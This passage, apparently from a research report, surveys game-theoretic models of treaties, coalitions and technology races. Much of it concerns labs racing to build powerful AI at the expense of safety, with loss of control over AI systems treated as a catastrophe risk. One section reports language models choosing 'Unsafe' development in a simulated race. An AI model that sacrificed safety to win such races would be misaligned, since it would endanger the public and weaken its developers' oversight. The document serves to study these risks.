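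Take the case in which each party's restraint is worth 1.5 to every party. During the punishment only the offender shows restraint, so each of the others receives 1.5. If they forgave it, each would receive 1.5n − 2. With two parties that is 1, so the injured party punishes. With three it is 2.5, so the injured parties forgive, and a party that expects forgiveness has no reason to behave. At most two parties can keep full restraint going, even though the patience they need falls as the group grows. (If they share a benefit of 3 instead, the same reasoning gives a limit of three.)

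If one country's restraint costs it c and benefits every country by d, at most (c + d)/d countries can keep the agreement. In Barrett's example, with a cost of 149 and a benefit of 1, all 150 countries can keep it, but each gains only 1. If the cost is 2 instead, each would gain 148 from universal restraint, but only three can keep the agreement. Barrett concludes that the whole world can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from it are small. The trade-off between breadth and depth therefore appears even when every country wants the same thing.

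The result depends on how many of the injured parties must prefer punishing to forgiving. In *A Climate Agreement with Full Participation* (2008), Camilla Bretteville Froyn and Jon Hovi showed that a much larger group can keep an agreement if only some members do the punishing. Suppose there are ten parties, each party's restraint is worth 1.5 to each of them, and the agreement lets only one injured party race for a round after a breach. That party receives 13.5, compared with 13 if it forgives, so it would rather punish. The offender receives 11.5 instead of 13, a loss of 1.5 for a breach that gained it 0.5. The other eight also receive 11.5 and would rather forgive. Barrett's test rules out this arrangement because those eight prefer forgiveness, while Froyn and Hovi accept it because one party would refuse to forgive. It is hard to imagine one government holding eight annoyed partners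 to such a plan, but the example shows that a threat of punishment can be more credible when fewer parties carry it out.

Institutions can also narrow punishments by defining what counts as a breach. Oye mentions CoCom, the committee through which the NATO countries and Japan restricted exports to the Soviet Union. It kept a list of prohibited goods, so members did not have to retaliate over sales of anything else.

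Some treaties rely on the threat that the whole agreement will end. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (on behalf of Canada) agreed to stop fur seal hunting at sea, which had nearly wiped out the herds. If one party broke the rules and the four could not agree on a remedy, any of them could end the treaty. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, the closing chapter of the FAO report, calls the treaty a success and argues that this threat gave all four a strong reason to comply.

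Members of larger agreements tend to face a weaker threat that leaving will end the agreement, or to have weaker duties. A locust-control agreement among Afghanistan, India, Iran and Pakistan lapses if membership falls below three, unless the remaining two choose to continue. The one for the Near East has the same threshold but 14 members, so 11 could leave without ending it. The International Plant Protection Convention, which had 81 parties when FAO described it, had no minimum membership and required very little. These few cases fit the theory, but they cannot show that the number of parties caused the difference.

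A credible threat also does not deter a party that no longer minds the consequences. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, notice from any one of the five powers ended the treaty for all of them. This did not deter Japan, whose government had come to prefer unrestricted building to a lower limit than Britain's and America's. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits expired two years later.

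### Why a coalition might stop at three

So far this section has not distinguished breaking an agreement from leaving it. But governments usually keep the treaties they sign, and they can legally stay out of a treaty. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models this choice. In the model, countries first decide whether to join. The members then do what is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself. The agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

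In the best-known version, identical countries decide how much pollution to clean up. Benefits are linear and costs are quadratic. With suitable units, each unit of cleanup is worth 1 to every country, however much has already been done, and q units cost the country that does them q²/2. Doubling the effort therefore quadruples the cost.

Cleaning the next unit then costs about q. A country acting alone stops at q = 1, where that cost equals its own benefit. In a coalition of k members, each member counts the benefit to all k and so cleans k units.

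Now suppose one member leaves.

1. It reduces its own effort from k to 1, which saves it (k² − 1)/2.
2. The remaining k − 1 members have one fewer country to consider, so each of them cleans one unit less.
3. Total cleaning falls by k − 1 because of the leaver and by another k − 1 because of the others, so the leaver loses benefits of 2(k − 1).

In a coalition of four, a member would save 7.5 and lose 6 by leaving, so it leaves. In a coalition of three, it would save 4 and lose 4, so it has no reason to leave. Larger coalitions are even less stable, because the saving grows with the square of the number of members. The calculation does not depend on the total number of countries, so the stable coalition has three members whether the world contains 5 countries or 200.

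FAO illustrates the result for ten countries, using larger units.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 3,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 6,200 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 32,600 |

An agreement with three members raises the world's total payoff from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the agreement achieves about 12% of the possible gain. With 100 countries, the same formulas give 0.12%. In this model, adding countries greatly reduces the share of the possible gain that the agreement achieves, even though the agreement does not shrink.

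The figure of three depends heavily on the shapes of the cost and benefit functions. FAO lists another cost function that gives a coalition of two, and a case with constant unit costs that gives none. If extra cleaning becomes less valuable as the total rises, the coalition can be any size up to the whole world, though Barrett found that large coalitions formed only when there was little to gain. Karp and Simon (2012) dispute that pattern. Without assuming particular formulas, they identify conditions under which a coalition can be large even when the potential gains are large.

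Another important assumption is that members always choose the most ambitious terms for the group, so each new member makes everyone's duties heavier and leaving more attractive. Michael Finus and Stefan Maus argued in *Modesty May Pay!* (2008) that members could do better by aiming lower. In the example above, if each member cleans only half as much as would be best for the coalition, a coalition of six is stable. Each member cleans 3 units, the same as in the three-country coalition, so the six members together clean twice as much.

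The model also assumes that members benefit from their own restraint even if most countries stay out. This is reasonable for pollution, but less so for weapons. Three states that disarm while their rivals keep building may be worse off than they would be without an agreement, so even the coalition of three could fail. The states might instead insist that the agreement take effect only when every serious rival has joined. That can work if there are few serious rivals, but it gives each of them a veto.

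Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which seems to be strong evidence that an agreement with many parties can hold. FAO argues that many countries would have acted anyway. It cites a 1988 US government estimate that the protocol's measures would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $1,373 billion in benefits even if no other country took part. With the others taking part, the estimated benefit rose to $3,575 billion. The United States therefore had clear reason to act alone, but the additional $2.2 trillion from cooperation was still a large gain. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, which changed the incentive to join.

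### When one mistaken actor is enough

In all of these models, the parties put their own interests first. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises even if every actor wants only the common good. In one example, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. Publication could help people develop defences but could also help someone make a weapon. If each scientist acts on their own judgment, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, because it takes only one of them to publish.

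Suppose a project's true value is −1, so it should not go ahead. Each actor estimates the value independently, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and proceeds if the estimate is above zero. Each actor then has a 16% chance of overestimating the value enough to proceed, and an 84% chance of holding back. The chance that five actors all hold back is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one proceeds is 58%. With ten actors it rises to 82%, even though no actor is more reckless or less competent than before.

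Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. The problem depends on how many actors are able to proceed, which is closer to the number of developers than to the number of parties to a treaty. It is also hard to solve with the threats described above, because a publication cannot be withdrawn once others have copied it, and somebody who sincerely believes that an act will benefit everyone may be willing to accept punishment for it.

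Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which actors in this position give weight to what the others think. They describe three ways to apply it. The actors can deliberate together before anyone acts. If they cannot talk, each can demand stronger evidence before acting, because its own judgment matters most when it is unusually optimistic. Or they can defer to the group, for example by following a majority vote, even if they still disagree.

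In the example with five actors, pooling their estimates and acting on the average would reduce the chance of a mistake from 58% to about 1%, and a majority vote would reduce it to 3%. If the actors could not communicate, each would have to act only when its estimate was above roughly 0.83, rather than zero, to bring the risk back to the 16% of a single actor. As with vetoes, these figures change if the actors' errors are correlated. If they all rely on the same flawed report, extra actors add less risk, but consulting them also helps less.

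Conformity has costs that the example leaves out. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their principle, because dissenters often made progress that most of their contemporaries would have stopped. An online critique, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, treats this as a serious objection. The objection is probably weaker for acts that could cause irreversible harm, because a society cannot recover from that harm as it can from most mistaken inventions, and it can try good inventions again later.

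Letting any actor stop a project does not solve the problem either. If the project's true value is +1 and each of five actors can block it, the same arithmetic gives a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly do so. A majority vote makes it less likely that a harmful project goes ahead or a beneficial one is blocked, but governments that insisted on consensus in Geneva might not join a body where others could outvote them.

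## How the number of competitors changes a technology race

The scientists in the airborne HIV example all wanted the same thing, but competitors usually do not, and each may cut corners or speed up to stay ahead. An additional competitor could therefore make a technology more dangerous even if it never makes a mistake itself. Here, the number of developers can matter whether or not anyone is negotiating a rule.

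### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of this problem, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
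4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team builds a safe AI, a team receives 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others.

A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The value of μ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions if μ is small, but usually not if μ is large.

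In this model, only the winning team can cause a disaster, so extra teams can affect the risk only by changing how careful the winner is.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the situation in AI research at the time, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival. On the other hand, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made its own AI less safe by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

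s = μ/(en),

unless this is more than 1, in which case every team chooses complete safety. Safety falls as n rises because a team in a crowded race is unlikely to win, so it rarely bears the consequences of its own carelessness. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

### What the teams know

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful while weak ones take more risks. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team only has to consider the second, which trails it by a gap of Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is large enough. Adding teams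 makes the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With n teams, the average gap is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the capability range with two teams and a sixth with five.

The table applies the formulas to a race with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
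| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous, especially with two teams. A team has more reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger is never greater when teams know no one's capability than when they know only their own or everyone's. Which of those two kinds of knowledge is more dangerous can vary. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities are public.

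More teams can also make a race safer. When teams know only their own capabilities and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72% if μ is 1, but lowers it from an already low 3% to about 1% if μ is 5. When μ is 5, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The teams in the model cannot make agreements, so knowing more about each other only helps them compete. The information result is therefore not an argument against inspections. Armstrong and his colleagues note that secrecy could make it harder to build trust. In a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

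Having teams pledge to donate some of their winnings may reduce the risk of disaster as much as having fewer teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by every firm to donate part of any extremely large profits. If five teams know each other's capabilities, as in the bottom row of the table, and each pledges half of its winnings and regards the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. The chance of disaster then falls from 67% to 52%, about the same as if two of the five teams had dropped out (53%). This depends on the winner keeping its promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such a powerful technology might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

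### How fast each laboratory goes

The teams in that model choose how careful to be. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) instead holds safety effort fixed and asks how fast each AI laboratory chooses to go. Each of N labs decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A larger share shortens what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

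During this period, any lab might cause a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, that destroys the value of every lab. Slower development gives safety research more time, but it also leaves more time for something to go wrong. In Gan's main scenario, the extra safety research matters more, so delay reduces the danger. If there is no catastrophe, each lab has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize.

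Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). A lab accepts another month of delay only if the hazard that month would remove, V, is above a threshold, which Gan calls the lab's hurdle. The derivation of the hurdle starts with N identical labs developing at the same pace, one of which considers arriving a month earlier.

1. Arriving a month earlier adds V to the hazard of the lab's own work. Each lab accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the industry total rises by V/N.
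2. The lab receives its payoff a month sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate.
3. Its chance of winning the prize rises by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N), where κ measures how strongly a head start affects the contest. Relative to everything the lab expects to receive, this is worth κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB).
4. The lab is indifferent when V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle:

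V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

If all the labs followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the hurdle would be only r, because they would count all of the hazard and one of them would win the prize whatever the pace. The racing hurdle is higher for two reasons. Each lab ignores the part of its hazard that falls on the other N − 1, which adds (N − 1)r. Each also hopes to take the prize from the others, which adds κ(N − 1)π. Both terms grow with N. The prize becomes a smaller share of the industry's value as N grows, but not by enough to offset the larger number of rivals to take it from.

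In Gan's main scenario, r is 0.25% a month, the prize is worth three times B, and κ is 0.075. At that value of κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5.

| Labs | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
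| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These are scenario values, not estimates of the real danger. The row for three labs reflects chosen assumptions. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set κ so that three labs would spend half of their computing power on research. Only the rows for two and four labs are results of the model. If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25% instead, the hurdle for three labs falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. If that probability is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed pace, because discounting and the ignored hazard alone would push the labs to go faster.

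Under a common rule, the takeoff period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%, regardless of the number of labs. The rule would reduce the risk by 47 percentage points with two labs and by 75 with four. Additional developers may therefore make an agreement harder to reach, but they also increase how much everyone would gain from it.

A rule that binds only some of the labs does much less. If one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the full rule would achieve. Requiring more safety work is similarly limited if the labs remain free to race. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, three racing labs spend all the rest on research, and the risk falls only to 54%.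 Gan uses this calculation to argue that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits but no limit on speed, might lower the risk but would not slow the race.

Factors other than the number of competitors could also change, as with the windfall clause. If there were three labs and the contest were half as sensitive to a head start, the chance of catastrophe would be 49%, slightly lower than with one fewer lab and the original sensitivity. A head start might matter less in a market where customers switch easily to a later but better product.

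### When extra rivals discourage effort

Gan's main calculation assumes that each of N labs accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so adding a lab makes each existing one less dangerous. This separates the effect of competition from the effect of having more places where an accident could happen, but it is not very realistic, since building a second nuclear reactor, for example, does not make the first one safer.

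If each lab's hazard is instead fixed at its three-lab level, the hurdle becomes 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π. With the same values as before, the hurdle is 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three labs, each additional lab makes the others race a little less hard, because each has a smaller chance of the prize and more reason to protect the business it would have anyway. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, but he does not claim that it always would.

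In the standard economic model of contests, which Gordon Tullock introduced in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), each contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If n equal contestants compete for a prize of 100, each spends 100(n − 1)/n².

| Contestants | Effort by each | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |

Additional rivals reduce each contestant's effort but still raise total effort. Studies of ordinary innovation also suggest that competition can become too intense to encourage effort. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2005) described an inverted-U relation, in which firms innovate most at an intermediate level of competition.

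The models give different results for individual effort mainly because they differ in who bears the consequences. Tullock's contestants pay for all of their own effort, so they cut back when their chance of winning falls. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, so the expected harm to the team falls along with its chance of winning. In Gan's main case, each lab's contribution to the shared risk shrinks as the number of labs grows. Extra rivals should therefore encourage recklessness when most of the harm would fall on others or only the winner would be harmed, and discourage spending when each competitor pays its own bills. Building a frontier AI system involves both, since a lab buys its own chips but shares the risk of a catastrophe with everyone.

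*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of cognitive work at or beyond human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely.

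They also find a critical number of firms, above which every firm races even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works. A firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why executives warn about the technology while they build it, and why some of them ask for regulation, since a rule that slows everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

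Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the same critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because they can then pursue both speed and safety. Limiting computing power might therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry, even if it would reduce the risk in a crowded one.

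Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about one firm's restraint, because they expect competitors to slow down in response to a convincing commitment. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too only if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2). With a prize three times B, this condition holds for two labs, is at the borderline for three, and fails for four. A unilateral commitment may therefore be more useful when there are few competitors.

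The gap between competitors could matter as much as their number. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager show in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can produce any desired level of safety, since a developer far ahead can be careful and still win. A wide gap also makes the leader safer in the public-information case above. This suggests that five competitors with one clear leader could be safer than two evenly matched ones, provided that those behind cannot do much harm. But the models mostly leave out the harms of concentration. Gan's payoffs, for example, do not include what customers might lose.

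### Publishing everything

Competition might also weaken if no lab could get ahead. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab immediately publishes its findings about capabilities, so all of them work from the same frontier.

When labs share a frontier, a lab that does more research brings forward everyone's arrival date together, so it gains no advantage in the contest for the prize. With separate frontiers, a lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only 1/N of the added hazard. With a shared frontier, its research has 1/N of the effect on both the arrival date and the hazard, so the two are in proportion again. The hurdle drops to r, the same as under a common rule, and no longer depends on N. If publication worked perfectly, the number of labs would not affect the pace.

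Gan lists several ways in which real publication falls short of this. If labs publish after a delay, each has a head start until it does. Labs can also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals can read what they publish, and the model leaves those rivals out. (Gan treats agreements between countries in a separate paper.)

The model is also limited because it keeps the number of labs constant and treats the danger as AI that escapes its developers' control. Publication could bring in developers who previously lacked the knowledge, including some who intend to cause harm. It could also fail to slow labs that race for reasons other than profit. The result shows that ending secrecy between competitors can remove their reason to race, but it does not reliably predict what would happen if companies put their most powerful models on the internet.

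### Experiments with people and language models

In all of these models, competitors work out their best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited participants online, paired them, and told each to act as a company developing a technology.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each additional round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end received 100 points. If the players were level, they split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds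 in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players had a considerable incentive to choose Unsafe. In a race of average length (nine rounds), two players who always chose Safe would each receive 59 points. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize, with a setback risk of only 10% even in the 90% group, and could expect about 99 points. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect 61 points in the 10% group, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Players in the 10% group therefore faced no real dilemma, since they did slightly better if both always chose Unsafe than if both always chose Safe.

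The experiment supported neither of its two preregistered hypotheses. Players did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The results in the paper's title come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who had chosen Safe and was level with the opponent, the odds were about 1.8 times as high.

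The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the player who was ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so these associations do not show causation.

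Every participant had one opponent, so the experiment cannot show what an additional rival would do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with language models that Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote, did vary the number of competitors. It also had seven models play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Individual people differed from one another much more than repeated runs of the same model usually did.

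For larger groups, they ran 180 races with two of the models.

| Players | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

There is no clear trend with group size, and the experiment could not have isolated one because larger groups also have different payoffs and longer instructions. The players share a fixed benefit in each round, so if everybody chooses Safe, each gains 0.33 points in a group of three but loses 0.2 in a group of five.

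It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. When the prompt for the models that played described the company's executive as willing to take risks instead of cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The number of competitors probably affected these models less than the description of the executive did.

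Laboratory games like these can test assumptions about behaviour, but they provide little evidence of how large an effect would be among states. Participants decide alone, quickly and for modest stakes, while a government has to persuade ministries and legislatures and may take years. The players could see each other's progress and accumulated risk after every round, which is much more than rival governments usually know. They also could not negotiate. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game leaves out the shared danger that drives the results in most of the models.

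The finding about opponents' choices may still be useful, because it does not depend on anyone liking risk. If officials also tend to match what a rival has just done, one reckless programme could start a race between otherwise cautious states, though visible restraint might spread in the same way. To test the effect of the number of competitors, an experiment would need to randomly assign people to groups of different sizes, keep the incentives as similar as possible, and make one player's setback harm everyone.

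## How fear of a hidden programme pushes a state to accelerate

In those experiments, players could see how far their opponent had advanced after every round, but a government may have to decide whether to race before it can find out what its rival is doing. Suppose two states are in the assurance game, and one suspects the other of running a hidden programme.

### How much suspicion is enough

With the payoffs used earlier, a state gets 4 from mutual restraint, 3 from racing alone, 2 from mutual racing and 0 from holding back while its rival races. If it assigns probability q to its rival having a hidden programme, restraint has an expected payoff of 4(1 − q), and racing has one of 3(1 − q) + 2q, or 3 − q. Racing is better when q is above one third. A state can therefore have good reason to race even if it believes its rival is probably honest.

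The threshold falls if being left behind is worse. If it brings −7 instead of 0, restraint is worth 4 − 11q, and the state races once q is above one tenth. The general formula is

q* = a/(a + b),

where a is what racing costs the state if the rival has no programme, and b is what racing saves it if the rival does have one. Here a is 1, and b rises from 2 to 9. (In the prisoner's dilemma a is negative, so the state races whatever q is.)

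The size of b also depends on whether racing would help. If the hidden programme is so far ahead that a crash effort would raise the state's payoff only from 0 to 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. Fear should therefore push a state hardest when it thinks its rival may be ahead but believes it could still catch up.

A government's suspicion is hard to keep below a threshold of one tenth. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a hidden programme, and its intelligence service would find half of all such programmes. In 100 cases like this, 80 rivals would have no programme, and the service would find 10 of the 20 programmes and miss the other 10. If the service finds nothing, the suspicion therefore falls only to 10 in 90, or about 11%, which is still above the threshold, so the state races.

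A state that suspects a rival of running a hidden programme might do better to keep investigating before it decides whether to race. If it puts the chance of such a programme at exactly one tenth, racing and restraint each have an expected value of 2.9, but learning the truth before choosing would raise that to 3.8. The state should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.9 for a reliable answer, provided the answer arrives before it has to choose.

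### Fear of the other side's fear

So far q has been a guess about the rival's programme, but the rival is guessing too. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. Each might still shoot because he fears the other is about to, or because he thinks the other fears the same of him.

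Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, turned this reasoning into a model in which two governments decide at the same time whether to arm. Mutual restraint brings each of them 0. A government that arms pays a cost c, which only it knows, and gains μ if the other stays unarmed. A government that stays unarmed while the other arms loses d. If it thinks the other will arm with probability p, it arms when

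c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd.

This is the earlier threshold in different notation. With c = 2, μ = 1 and d = 4, a government arms once p reaches one third.

A government whose cost of arming is below μ will arm whatever it expects the other to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that d is 10, μ is 0.4, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Only 5% of governments will then arm regardless, so in about 90% of pairs both governments would prefer mutual restraint.

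Every government knows about the 5%. At that level of risk, governments with costs of up to 0.88 would rather arm, which raises the share that arm to 11%. Governments can work this out too, and at a risk of 11%, those with costs of up to 1.46 also arm. The share keeps rising, to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%, so the only equilibrium is an arms race, whichever two governments meet.

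Fear spreads this far only if there are enough governments at each level of cost to alarm those at the next. Baliga and Sjöström show that, for every c, the share of governments with costs of c or less must be at least c/d. If the same 5% were committed to arming but every other government had a cost of at least 4, the reasoning would stop at the first step, because a government with a cost of 4 arms only if it puts the risk of the other side arming at 37.5% or more. All the others could therefore hold back. The process also fails to start if one side's preferences are public knowledge, because it depends on mutual distrust.

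Real officials may not follow the argument to the end. If they stopped after three steps, they would put the chance of a rival arming at 27%, which is far from certain but over five times the share of governments committed to arming. The model probably overstates how often fear leads to a race, but it explains how a small, well-founded suspicion can grow without new evidence.

### When talk helps

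Governments could tell each other that they don't intend to arm. Economists call such statements cheap talk because a government loses nothing by making them and isn't bound by them. The statements seem useless here because every government, peaceful or not, wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has the same reason to sound peaceful.

Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which governments' announcements convey information. Before deciding whether to arm, each government says it is a hawk or a dove. Governments with the lowest costs of arming ("very tough") and those with the highest ("normal") both say dove, while those in between ("fairly tough") say hawk. If both governments say hawk, neither arms. If one says hawk and the other dove, both arm. If both say dove, the very tough governments arm and the normal ones do not.

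No government gains by changing its message. A normal government that said "hawk" would end up in a race with every government that said "dove", which is most of them. A very tough government says "dove" to keep its rivals unarmed. A fairly tough government mainly wants to match its rival's choice, and saying "hawk" removes any doubt about what will happen next. Because fairly tough governments identify themselves by saying "hawk", two governments that both say "dove" can each rule out that the other is fairly tough, which is enough to stop the fear from spreading.

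Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium conditions imply that, in the numerical example, 19% of governments are very tough, 17% fairly tough and 64% normal. With talk, the chance that both governments hold back rises from zero to 44%. If μ is a tenth as large, so that 0.5% of governments are committed to arming, the chance is 73%, and it approaches 100% as that share shrinks. But in the first case, talk also creates a 24% chance that one government arms while the other trusts it and does not.

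The two sides can also ignore each other's messages, and then the race happens as before. Talk helps only if the problem is uncertainty about motives. Baliga and Sjöström note that it cannot fix a faulty warning system, which was the source of fear in Schelling's formal model, or dissuade a government that would arm regardless. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, also concludes from a model of crises that adversaries' cheap talk can change perceptions of their intentions.

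### Why a longer detection lag makes cheating pay

A government might sincerely intend to hold back today and still be tempted to cheat if it could do so undetected. The detection lag is the time between a rival's secret advance and its discovery. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask how long this lag can be before mutual restraint breaks down. Their model is about two AI firms, but they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

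Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. A disaster is possible only once a firm gets ahead of safety research. It then arrives at hazard rate λ and ends both firms' profits. Restraint means developing at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. The hazard rate can increase as firms move further ahead, but the results are easiest to follow when it is constant.

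If the firms can see each other's capabilities, there are three regions. The right-hand column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

| Hazard | What the firms can sustain | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; always racing is no longer an equilibrium strategy | Above 1 |

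In the low region, the danger is so small compared with the profits that both firms would rather both race than both pace themselves. This game is called Deadlock, and no amount of inspection would change the firms' preference. In the high region, a firm would not gain from racing even if its rival never responded, so pacing can continue however long a response would take.

The lag matters in the middle region, where both firms prefer mutual pacing to a mutual race, but each would like to get ahead if the other were slow to respond. Suppose the firms have been pacing, and each keeps its new models hidden for a time L before releasing them.

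1. One firm secretly increases its speed from g to 1.
2. After a time L, its first more advanced models come out. It earns more from them, the danger begins, and the rival discovers what has happened.
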